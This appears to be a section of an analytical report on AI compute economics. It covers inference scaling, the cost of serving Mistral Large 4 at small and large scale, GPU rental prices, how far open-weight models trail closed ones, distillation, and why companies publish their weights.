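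In computer security, a model's success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses, so each doubling of the token budget raises the rate by about the same amount. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measures the gain by how long a task would take a human if the model succeeds at it 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that task length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

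An independent user can easily pay for a sevenfold gain from 20 times the compute on an important task, since a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average. The large holder's advantage begins at budgets the user can't afford, where the evidence is thinner. AISI mentions a test in which a model spent up to a billion tokens rebuilding existing software and made progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the same average price per token, a billion tokens would cost about $200.

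### The cost of longer tasks

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate where additional spending stops being worthwhile. The chart shows how the length of task that a model completes half the time rises with the money spent on running it. Each model's "sweet spot" is where it does an hour's worth of human work at the lowest cost. Beyond that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the task by less than 10%. Ord placed the "saturation point" where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the task by only 1%.

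Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour at their cheapest on this chart. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer task therefore costs about $240 and the shorter one about $10, a difference of around 25 times for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour on 1.5-hour tasks, the longest it could handle, and would still fail half the time. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

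When returns diminish this quickly, a large holder gets only a modest lead from spending more on the same model. But Ord also suspected that the best models' record results depended on ever higher spending, which would put the newest abilities out of reach for ordinary users. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found instead that the cost of AI work relative to human work had not risen across successive frontier models. Even when it limited AI spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. At Ord's rate for engineers, that limit is $3.75 per hour of human work.

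Some of the disagreement comes from treating all spending on inference alike. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a task twice as long may need twice as many steps, whether a person or a model does it. That differs from spending more on extra reasoning because a model is close to the limit of its ability. A better model can handle longer tasks before it reaches that limit, so someone with a small budget would benefit from better weights even without buying more compute per hour of work.

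According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord has also argued that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute each time a model runs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. If so, to keep their advantage, the largest hardware owners would have to keep finding problems that need still more compute, because answers that are expensive at first soon become affordable to everyone.

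### When the number of copies decides

Running more copies on separate tasks doesn't bring diminishing returns in the same way, as long as there are tasks left to do. But chips used for longer reasoning aren't available to run more copies. Ord points out that if each copy uses 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

The number of copies matters most when the volume of work is large and there is a deadline. A company that has to review a million contracts before a merger closes may need thousands of copies, but a company with a year to do it may need only a few. In a project whose parts depend on each other, some of the work has to happen in order, and that puts a limit on what copies can do. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n copies divide the rest evenly, the project goes faster by a factor of:

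1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

If 5% of a task has to be done one step at a time, ten copies of the model finish it about 7 times as fast as one copy, and 10,000 copies finish it about 20 times as fast. The owner running 10,000 copies has a thousand times as many as the owner running ten, but finishes only about three times as fast. The same limit would apply to copies doing AI research if they had to wait for experiments to finish.

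### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg's safety argument depends on defenders using their additional hardware to outdo attackers who have the same models. In software security, this could work if the defenders search for flaws first, because an attacker with the same model and fewer chips would mostly find flaws that the defenders had already repaired.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each search by the model has a 1% chance of finding any given one. An attacker can afford ten searches. The defender goes first and repairs everything it finds:

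| Defender's searches | Flaws left on average | Flaws the attacker then finds on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 96 |
| 100 | 366 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

With ten times the attacker's compute, the defender removes almost two-thirds of the flaws, but the attacker still finds 35 and may need only one. With 100 times the compute, the defender leaves the attacker almost nothing to find. A defender can therefore overcome the attacker's advantage of needing only one success, but doing so takes a very large lead in compute.

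Flaws that are hard to find make the defender's job much harder. Suppose the program also has 1,000 flaws, each of which a search has only a 0.01% chance of finding. After 1,000 searches, the defender will have missed about 905 of them. The attacker, running the same model with 1% of the compute, can do ten searches, which have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of the flaws the defender missed.

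Real defenders also have to repair each flaw without breaking the program and then get everyone to install the update, and an attacker can exploit the delay. The organisation with the most chips may have no access to the systems that need protecting. Even if a laboratory wants to stop attacks, a hospital or a small town may not be able to use the laboratory's chips to defend itself.

Tests of AI attackers don't yet show how such contests would turn out. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access, and expected it to do better with more compute. But the test networks were easier targets than real ones, and success against them is little evidence of how a model would do against a defender using the same model.

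A defender may also have to spread its compute over far more systems than an attacker does. If a defender has 1,000 times the attacker's compute but divides it equally among 10,000 separate systems, an attacker who concentrates on one of them has ten times the defender's compute there. This matters less when the systems run the same software, because the defender can search it for flaws once and send the repair to all of them. Organisations that have written their own programs or configured their networks in unusual ways are at a much greater disadvantage.

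## What it costs to run a model at large and small scale

The comparisons so far assume that everyone pays the same price for each unit of compute. But a company that serves thousands of people at once gets far more text out of each chip than someone who runs the same model alone. If that saving kept growing with scale, the largest hardware owners would have a permanent cost advantage, even if everyone had the same weights.

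### Why sharing a model makes it cheaper

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them, and the reading is slower. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory and can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from it. It can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 590 in the time it takes to read one byte.

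At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. A chip working for a single user does two operations per byte when it could do 590, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Providers fill this idle time by batching requests. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every conversation in the batch. Until the batch reaches about 295 requests (590 ÷ 2), adding another hardly lengthens the step, so doubling the batch nearly halves the cost per token. Beyond that point, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and the step time grows in proportion to the batch.

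The saving from processing requests together levels off sooner when conversations are long. The requests share one read of the model's weights, but the chips must also read a separate working record of each conversation, which grows with its length. If the weights take up 500 GB and each record takes up 1 GB, the chips read 51 GB per token with ten requests, 1.5 GB with 1,000 and 1.05 GB with 10,000. The last tenfold increase cuts the reading per token by only 30%.

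Larger batches can also make each user wait longer. According to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running that model on free serving software, allowing more tokens in a batch raises both total output and delay. Mistral, a French AI company, passes part of the saving on to customers by charging half price for high-volume work submitted in batches.

The saving depends on the number of requests, not on how many people send them. A researcher who sends 300 documents to a rented server at once can fill a batch as well as 300 people sending one each.

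### Fitting Mistral Large 4 into memory

Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the model has about 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, or 52 billion counting the layers that handle input and output. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through four of 128 experts, plus one that every token uses.

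The hardware still has to hold all the experts, because the next token may need different ones. The weights take up 1,050 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 525 GB at 4 bits.

| Hardware | Memory | 8-bit weights (1,050 GB) | 4-bit weights (525 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | Would take 33 cards | Would take 17 cards |
| Four B200s | 720 GB | Don't fit | Fit |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | Don't fit | Fit, barely |
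| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Fit | Fit |

The H100 server has less free memory than the table suggests. Nvidia's 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the model's size to about 590 GB and leaves only 50 GB for the records of conversations. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the compressed version runs on four B200s or B300s. For the standard version, *Mistral Large 4* (KIberblick, 2026) cites documentation that calls for eight B300s.

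Compression can also reduce quality somewhat. The vLLM project observed worse results from the 4-bit version of the earlier Mistral Large 3 on texts longer than 64,000 tokens and recommended the 8-bit weights for those. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but a software fallback lets it and other older chips run the compressed weights.

A patient hobbyist could also run the model on a workstation with 700 GB of ordinary memory. Each token requires only about 24.5 GB of the 4-bit weights, so if the workstation could read its memory at 500 GB a second, it might produce up to 20 tokens a second. That would be fast enough for a conversation but far too slow for an agent that writes millions of tokens.

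### One user on a rented server

Eight H100s cost $21.92 an hour at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 each. KIberblick reports that Artificial Analysis measured Large 4's output at 161 tokens a second when hosted. If a lone user got the same speed from the rented server, the cost would be:

161 × 3,600 = 579,600 tokens an hour

$21.92 ÷ 0.5796 = $37.82 per million tokens

A month on the server costs about $16,000 and would produce 417 million tokens in a single stream, which is about $38 per million. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so the lone user would pay about 18 times as much. Mistral charged $4.18 when it previewed the model three weeks before the release, and at that price the lone user would have paid about nine times as much.

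These figures assume that the server generates tokens continuously. If the user rented it all month but used it only a tenth of the time, each million tokens would cost $378.

Counting only output exaggerates the difference, because Mistral also charges $0.70 per million input tokens. An agent that reads ten tokens for every one it writes would cost $9.10 per million output tokens through Mistral. The lone user would pay about four times as much, or somewhat more if we include the server's reading time. If the agent kept rereading the same text, Mistral's discount for repeated input would cut the $9.10 to about $2.80 and raise the ratio to nearly 14.

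A list price isn't necessarily the cost of providing the service, since a company may sell at a loss to win customers. A comparison based on the server's physical limits doesn't depend on Mistral's pricing. The eight chips can together read 26.8 trillion bytes a second. The table assumes that they do nothing but read 4-bit weights, and that tokens are routed to experts at random.

| Requests at once | Experts in use | Weights read per step | Lowest possible cost per million tokens |
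|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24.5 GB | $5.57 |
| 10 | 35 | 149 GB | $3.38 |
| 100 | 123 | 503 GB | $1.14 |

Even at the physical limit, a lone user would pay more than twice Mistral's price of $2.10. But someone running 100 requests at once might get close to that price. To match it, the server would have to produce about 2,900 tokens a second in total, or 29 per request.

In the table, batching also saves less at first with this model than with one that uses all its weights for every token. A batch of 100 requests reduces the cost only about fivefold, because different requests need different experts and the chips have to read nearly all the experts. Each expert serves an average of only about three of the 100 requests. The batch would need about 9,400 requests for each expert to serve an average of 295, the number needed to keep the H100's arithmetic units fully occupied. An eight-chip server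 has far too little memory for that many conversations.

### How large a provider has to be

Providers deal with this by spreading one copy of the model over many chips. Nine H100 servers, each with its own 4-bit copy of Large 4, would have a total of about 450 GB of memory left for conversations. If the same 72 chips shared one copy, they would have about 5,170 GB left, more than 11 times as much, and could process much larger batches.

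Nvidia, which sells the hardware, claims a tenfold performance gain for Mistral Large 3 on a system that links 72 of its newer chips, compared with its older H200. The comparison combines the benefit of spreading the model across many chips with the benefit of better chips, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Splitting a model's weights across more chips frees memory on each one, but the gain shrinks as the group grows. With 72 H100s, the weights take up about 10% of the memory, and doubling the number of chips adds only about 6% to the space left on each. Larger groups also have to exchange more data between chips. Renting 72 H100s would cost about $197 an hour, which a medium-sized company could easily afford but a hobbyist could not. For saving memory in this way, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents offer little advantage over a few hundred.

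A busy provider can further divide its chips between reading prompts and writing answers, since reading mostly takes arithmetic and writing mostly takes memory reads. NVIDIA describes software that does this and balances the workloads. The provider needs enough traffic to keep both groups of chips busy. Beyond that, it just adds more groups to handle more traffic.

High utilisation is another advantage of having many customers. Suppose each customer is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the provider keeps enough capacity for the average load plus two standard deviations:

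| Customers | Average number active | Capacity needed | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,600 | 99% |

Going from 10,000 customers to a million improves utilisation by only five percentage points. Real customers also tend to be active during the same working hours, which leaves chips idle at night unless the provider has customers in other time zones or other work for the chips.

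Bulk electricity contracts save little. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A provider that paid half as much for electricity would save 7 cents an hour, less than 3% of the price of renting the H100.

Size can be a disadvantage in getting power, because a large supply is harder to obtain. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) reports that North American utilities quote four to seven years for a grid connection. (Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in AI chips.) The largest companies look for sites of 100 megawatts or more, while a small operator can install chips at a factory or power plant with two megawatts to spare.

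Large companies borrow more cheaply. Burch, a researcher at an investment firm, and Margulies, who runs a compute company, put the interest rate at 9% for established neoclouds and at least 11% for newcomers. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, each payment is about 5% higher at 11% than at 9%.

Designing chips in-house saves money only at a much larger scale. Suppose a design costs $1 billion and saves $5,000 on every chip. The company breaks even at 200,000 chips, and at two million the design costs $500 a chip. Few companies could use that many chips, so only the largest hardware owners get this advantage, though it too levels off. Google shares some of the benefit by renting its chips to customers such as Anthropic, at a price it sets.

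### Buying tokens instead of chips

An independent user can benefit from batching without running a server. If several companies host the same open-weight model, they compete on price, and the user can buy tokens from the cheapest, paying for only a tiny share of a full server.

Licences can restrict this competition. According to KIberblick, anyone may run Large 4 internally or build it into a product, but a company that sells access to a hosted model needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 only from companies in groups with at least $20 million in revenue. At release, Large 4 was available through OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft as well as Mistral, but Mistral can influence who sells it and on what terms. Large 3 was available from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Together AI, as The Decoder reported.

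Competition between models limits what any one developer can charge. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the average task cost $2.06 with Mistral's Large 4. With two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it cost $5.01 and $0.60 respectively, and the DeepSeek model also scored higher than Large 4. Per-task costs are a better guide than token prices, because a model with cheap tokens may use many of them.

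Users can also rent many chips briefly instead of a few for a long time. Eight H100s for 1,000 hours and 8,000 H100s for one hour both come to 8,000 chip-hours, or $21,920 at the transaction price. If the work can run in parallel, the 8,000 chips finish in an hour what would take eight chips six weeks. An independent user could therefore work as fast as a laboratory for a few hours, if someone would rent out that many chips for so short a time.

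Owners of large clusters usually want longer commitments. Burch and Margulies describe most compute contracts as take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Neoclouds borrow against this guaranteed income, and their lenders strongly prefer multi-year contracts. If the shortest available contract for 8,000 chips were a month, the one-hour job would cost $15.8 million.

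Sellers offer shorter reservations at higher prices. Amazon's Capacity Blocks let customers prepay to use chips for a chosen period, at $5.97 per H100-hour in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The same 8,000 chip-hours would cost $47,760 at that rate, more than double the transaction price but far less than a month's rent. Customers who buy tokens by the million don't need to reserve chips, as long as the host has spare capacity and allows that many requests at once.

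### Shortages and rising rents

In a shortage, who gets chips depends on more than price. Burch and Margulies write that leading neoclouds such as Nebius wouldn't allocate capacity to most buyers because they prefer larger and more creditworthy ones. The remaining buyers pay more to smaller providers, which also pay more to borrow. Compute brokers told Burch and Margulies that demand exceeded supply by 50 to one, but that figure is anecdotal and probably counts some buyers more than once because they approached several sellers.

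Owners can also keep the chips for themselves. Burch and Margulies found that second-hand GPUs had become scarce because operators, including Meta, were holding on to their old ones. They note that selling a used chip might help a competitor. A company that runs both an AI laboratory and a cloud business faces a similar choice whenever its researchers need capacity that customers want to rent.

Large developers also run short of compute. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, the investor Tunguz (April 2026) blamed the shortage for outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI. But both companies had most of their capacity under long contracts, while someone renting by the hour had no guarantee of getting any.

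Small users generally pay advertised prices, which are often well above the $2.74 used in the Mistral example:

| Eight H100s | Rent per hour | Cost per million tokens for one user at 161 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| October transaction price | $21.92 | $38 |
| Lambda, October list price | $31.92 | $55 |
| Amazon, on demand | $55.04 | $95 |
| Google, July list price | $88.49 | $153 |

The Google price comes from IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), which found that the most expensive H100s cost eight to nine times as much as the cheapest. Some of that difference reflects reliability, networking and support, but a user who can shop around stands to save more than one tied to a single cloud.

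The price series all show that rents for the newest chips rose steeply in 2026, but they differ on older chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April that rents for H100s on one-year contracts had risen 40%. Between August and October, IntuitionLabs found increases of 15% for Amazon's Capacity Blocks and 21% for H100s from Runpod, another provider. But Burch and Margulies put the H100 at only about $2.00 an hour in June.

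*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price of renting the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 for an older group that includes the H100, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for still older chips. Because the H100's group also includes weaker chips such as the A100, and the listings change from month to month, its median is a poor measure of the H100's own price.

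The increase followed a long decline. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) described H100 rents falling from $8 an hour to around $3 by December 2025, and quoted an index that fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. The October 2026 transaction price lies between the two index figures. If the two series are comparable, the 2026 rise reversed only part of the earlier decline, although it came at a bad time for renters without a contract.

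### Do falling prices remove the advantage?

The cost of an answer depends on more than rents, since a better model may need fewer parameters or fewer tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the total cost of reaching a given test score fell, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the test by the lowest price any provider charged for them.

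The cost fell five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best score for their price. Open-weight models were also analyzed separately because anyone can host them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Among these models, better algorithms accounted for an estimated threefold fall per year, after the effect of cheaper hardware was removed.

Individual rates of decline differ widely from the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The data for SWE-bench Verified, a software test, were too sparse to establish that the price fell at all. An earlier study found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year, but it used prices per token, which don't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

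Meanwhile, the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. Prices for an existing ability can fall quickly while each new ability is still expensive when it first appears, which helps explain why Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether high inference costs persist.

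How soon an independent user can afford a result that a large hardware owner can buy today depends on the difference in their budgets and how fast prices fall. Suppose the owner can spend 1,000 times as much on a task as the user. If the price of the same result falls tenfold a year, the user can afford it after three years. The wait is two years if the price falls 31-fold a year, a little over four if it falls fivefold, and 13 if it falls 1.7-fold.

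Gundlach and colleagues' data end before most of the rise in hardware rents. If better hardware would normally have cut the cost of an answer by a factor of 1.4 over a year, but rents rose 35% instead, a five- to tenfold fall in that cost would shrink to between 2.6- and 5.3-fold. The cost would still fall, though considerably more slowly, provided that models kept improving at the same rate.

### The lesson of Grosch's law

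People have mistaken a temporary economy of scale in computing for a permanent one before. In the early 1950s, the American computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost:

power = k × cost²

Under this rule, a machine that costs twice as much does four times the work, so each calculation costs half as much. A machine that costs ten times as much does 100 times the work. The rule held reasonably well for the mainframes of the time, so it made sense to buy the largest computer available and share it among many users.

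Microprocessors ended the cost advantage of large computers. Manufacturers could put a whole processor on one chip and sell millions of them, which spread the cost of design and factories over many small machines. By the 1980s, a personal computer offered more calculations per dollar than a mainframe. Manufacturing at scale still lowered costs, but now even a person who bought one computer benefited.

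Spending 1,000 times as much on renting AI chips buys roughly 1,000 times the computing power. Grosch's law would imply a million times, so it clearly doesn't hold here. Google's contract with SpaceX, at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, suggests that the largest buyers may get less computing power per dollar than smaller ones.

Small hardware can even be better value. The RTX 5090 reads 1.79 trillion bytes a second from memory, about half the H100's rate, and rents from about 14 cents an hour. At that price, it provides around ten times as much memory speed per dollar as an H100 at $2.74 an hour. The cheapest listing may be unreliable, but at 50 cents an hour the card would still provide about three times as much.

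This helps only if the model fits in the card's 32 GB. A 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token takes up 15 GB at 4 bits, so the card could produce at most 119 tokens a second, at a cost of about 33 cents per million tokens. That is less than a sixth of Mistral's price for Large 4, even without batching, so the independent user already has the cheaper option for work that a model of this size can do well. Large 4 needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so a lone user who wants to run it still has to pay for a server, including unused capacity that could have served other people.

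## How far open-weight models trail, and who supplies them

Independent users who run a capable model, on a home graphics card or a rented server, almost always use weights that a company trained and published. How powerful their AI can be therefore depends on how soon someone publishes a model close to the frontier, and on whether companies keep publishing such models.

### The measured lags

Researchers measure the lag by finding when a closed model first did as well as a given open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis scale that allows comparisons over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model,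 Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models are usually further behind than their lag on release day, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. If a new open model came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, users would be 114 days behind on average.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average lag was four months, up from the three months Epoch AI had earlier found for January 2023 to October 2025.

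"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on 1 January, a better one replaces it on 1 April, and an open-weight model scores 100 on 1 May. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model reached that score, which gives a lag of four months. Epoch AI counts from the last day the best model scored no higher, which gives one month.

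In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months in computer security. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek's model did worse. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

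In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a separate Epoch AI index. The two studies used different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer.

Someone with a single graphics card has to use a smaller model and is further behind. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Emberson compared the best models that fit on one consumer card with frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A copy of their text on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for an RTX 5090, which could run models with up to about 40 billion parameters. That estimate is now more than a year old.

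### Why open models may be further behind than they look

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI thinks this affects its own estimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. It also warned that developers are particularly likely to optimise small models for specific benchmarks.

The results also vary with the task. The Israeli security company A Security built new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have seen them in training. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five closed models. On that task, the open-weight models did not trail the closed models tested, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

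AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a very different result when they tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. They measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored far lower, The Decoder reported. CAISI had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out.

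Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to use the same tests for every year, because each benchmark is suited to models from a particular era. Models from 2026 may all get nearly full marks on a test that was hard in 2023, so the test can't separate them, while models from 2023 all score close to zero on a test that is hard in 2026.

Some errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

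For many users, the more important date is when a model becomes good enough for their work. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough". It thinks open-weight models reached that standard in April 2026, or by July at the latest, which is a lag of five to eight months.

### Converting a lag into a gap

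The gap in performance is the lag multiplied by how fast the frontier rises. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a lag of four months would imply a gap of about 5 points. But Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the lenient standard behind the four-month figure. Under a stricter standard the lag is six months, which converts to 7 points, close to the measured value. Six months is therefore the better figure for converting time into performance.

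If open-weight models trail a steadily rising frontier by a constant length of time, the gap in scores is also constant, D(t) = c. The index fits this pattern fairly well so far. The average gap was about 7 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis and 8 points in the first five months of 2026, a difference too small to show a trend.

The frontier rises in steps, so a new closed model can widen the gap overnight. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, a nine-point lead that the lag in months doesn't show.

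In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169 two months earlier. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained between 2 and 3 points in that time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that this is a single data point. But if progress has sped up, the same lag in months now means a larger gap in points.

### The companies behind open-weight models

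The largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 came almost entirely from Chinese companies, by RedMonk's count in September. Amazon's Ergo has since joined the few exceptions. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute went into training some of the open and closed models on its index:

| Model | Release | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
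| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open weights | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open weights | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Epoch AI calls the two closed-model figures speculative. If they are roughly right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training compute, and slightly outscored Grok 4 with less than an eightieth. A company that follows the frontier can evidently manage with much less hardware than one that leads it.

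Even so, no hobbyist could have trained these models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, that is 6.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $18 million at the October 2026 transaction price. An eight-chip server would take 96 years to do the same work. The developer also has to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs.

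About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, run by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Losing access to chips does hurt Chinese developers. They had been renting advanced chips in other Asian countries, and the United States tightened its rules on this in 2026. Z.ai postponed releases as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind. This forecast assumes that Chinese developers also find it harder to learn from American models.

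### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can save a great deal of compute through distillation. They send many questions to a strong "teacher" model, collect its answers, discard the bad ones, and train a "student" model to produce similar answers. The student learns from the teacher's solutions instead of having to find its own by trial and error.

A developer who collected a million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each, at $25 per million tokens, would pay $125,000 for the 5 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the $18 million for DeepSeek's training run. The student model would still need ordinary training first to be capable enough to learn from the solutions.

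Meta made Muse Glimmer, the open-weight model it released in August 2026, by distilling a larger model that it keeps private. Users of Muse Glimmer therefore benefit from the hardware Meta used to train both models.

Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of doing this improperly, within a week of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October.

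How far followers trail will depend partly on which side of this dispute is right. If they depend heavily on distillation, they can't catch up with a model until its developer gives them some access to it, and better defences against distillation will leave them further behind. If they depend mainly on their own research, those defences will make little difference. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at attacking software. One possible reason is that American models often refuse such requests, so a model trained on their answers would have few examples to copy.

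### Why companies publish weights

Publishing an expensive model makes commercial sense if it helps sell something else. According to RedMonk, Nvidia's open models encourage people to buy its chips, IBM sells consulting and software around its Granite models, and Alibaba and Google use their models to attract customers to their clouds. Google and Meta can also pay for model development with advertising revenue.

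Companies that mainly make models have less reason to give them away. DeepSeek and Moonshot have no advertising business to fund them, but the Chinese government supports them, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and treats open-weight models as a way to get there. Chinese models' share of the tokens that businesses used through OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

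Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open-weight models cost a lot to develop and often lack a clear business model. Amazon published Ergo a year later. Its cloud business can earn money from people who run open models, so Amazon has much the same motive as Alibaba and Google.

### Signs that some are stopping

Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of Muse Spark, its main model of 2026. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence, but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. An independent user can still run the larger model, but fewer cloud companies may be free to host it.

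Companies are also taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release Llama 3.1's and never released the weights of Behemoth, a larger model. RedMonk thinks these delays are increasingly due to commercial considerations rather than safety reviews.

OpenAI closed its models after GPT-2 but released the open-weight gpt-oss in 2025. When the White House hinted at a ban on Chinese models, 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models, with Google and OpenAI signing a day later.

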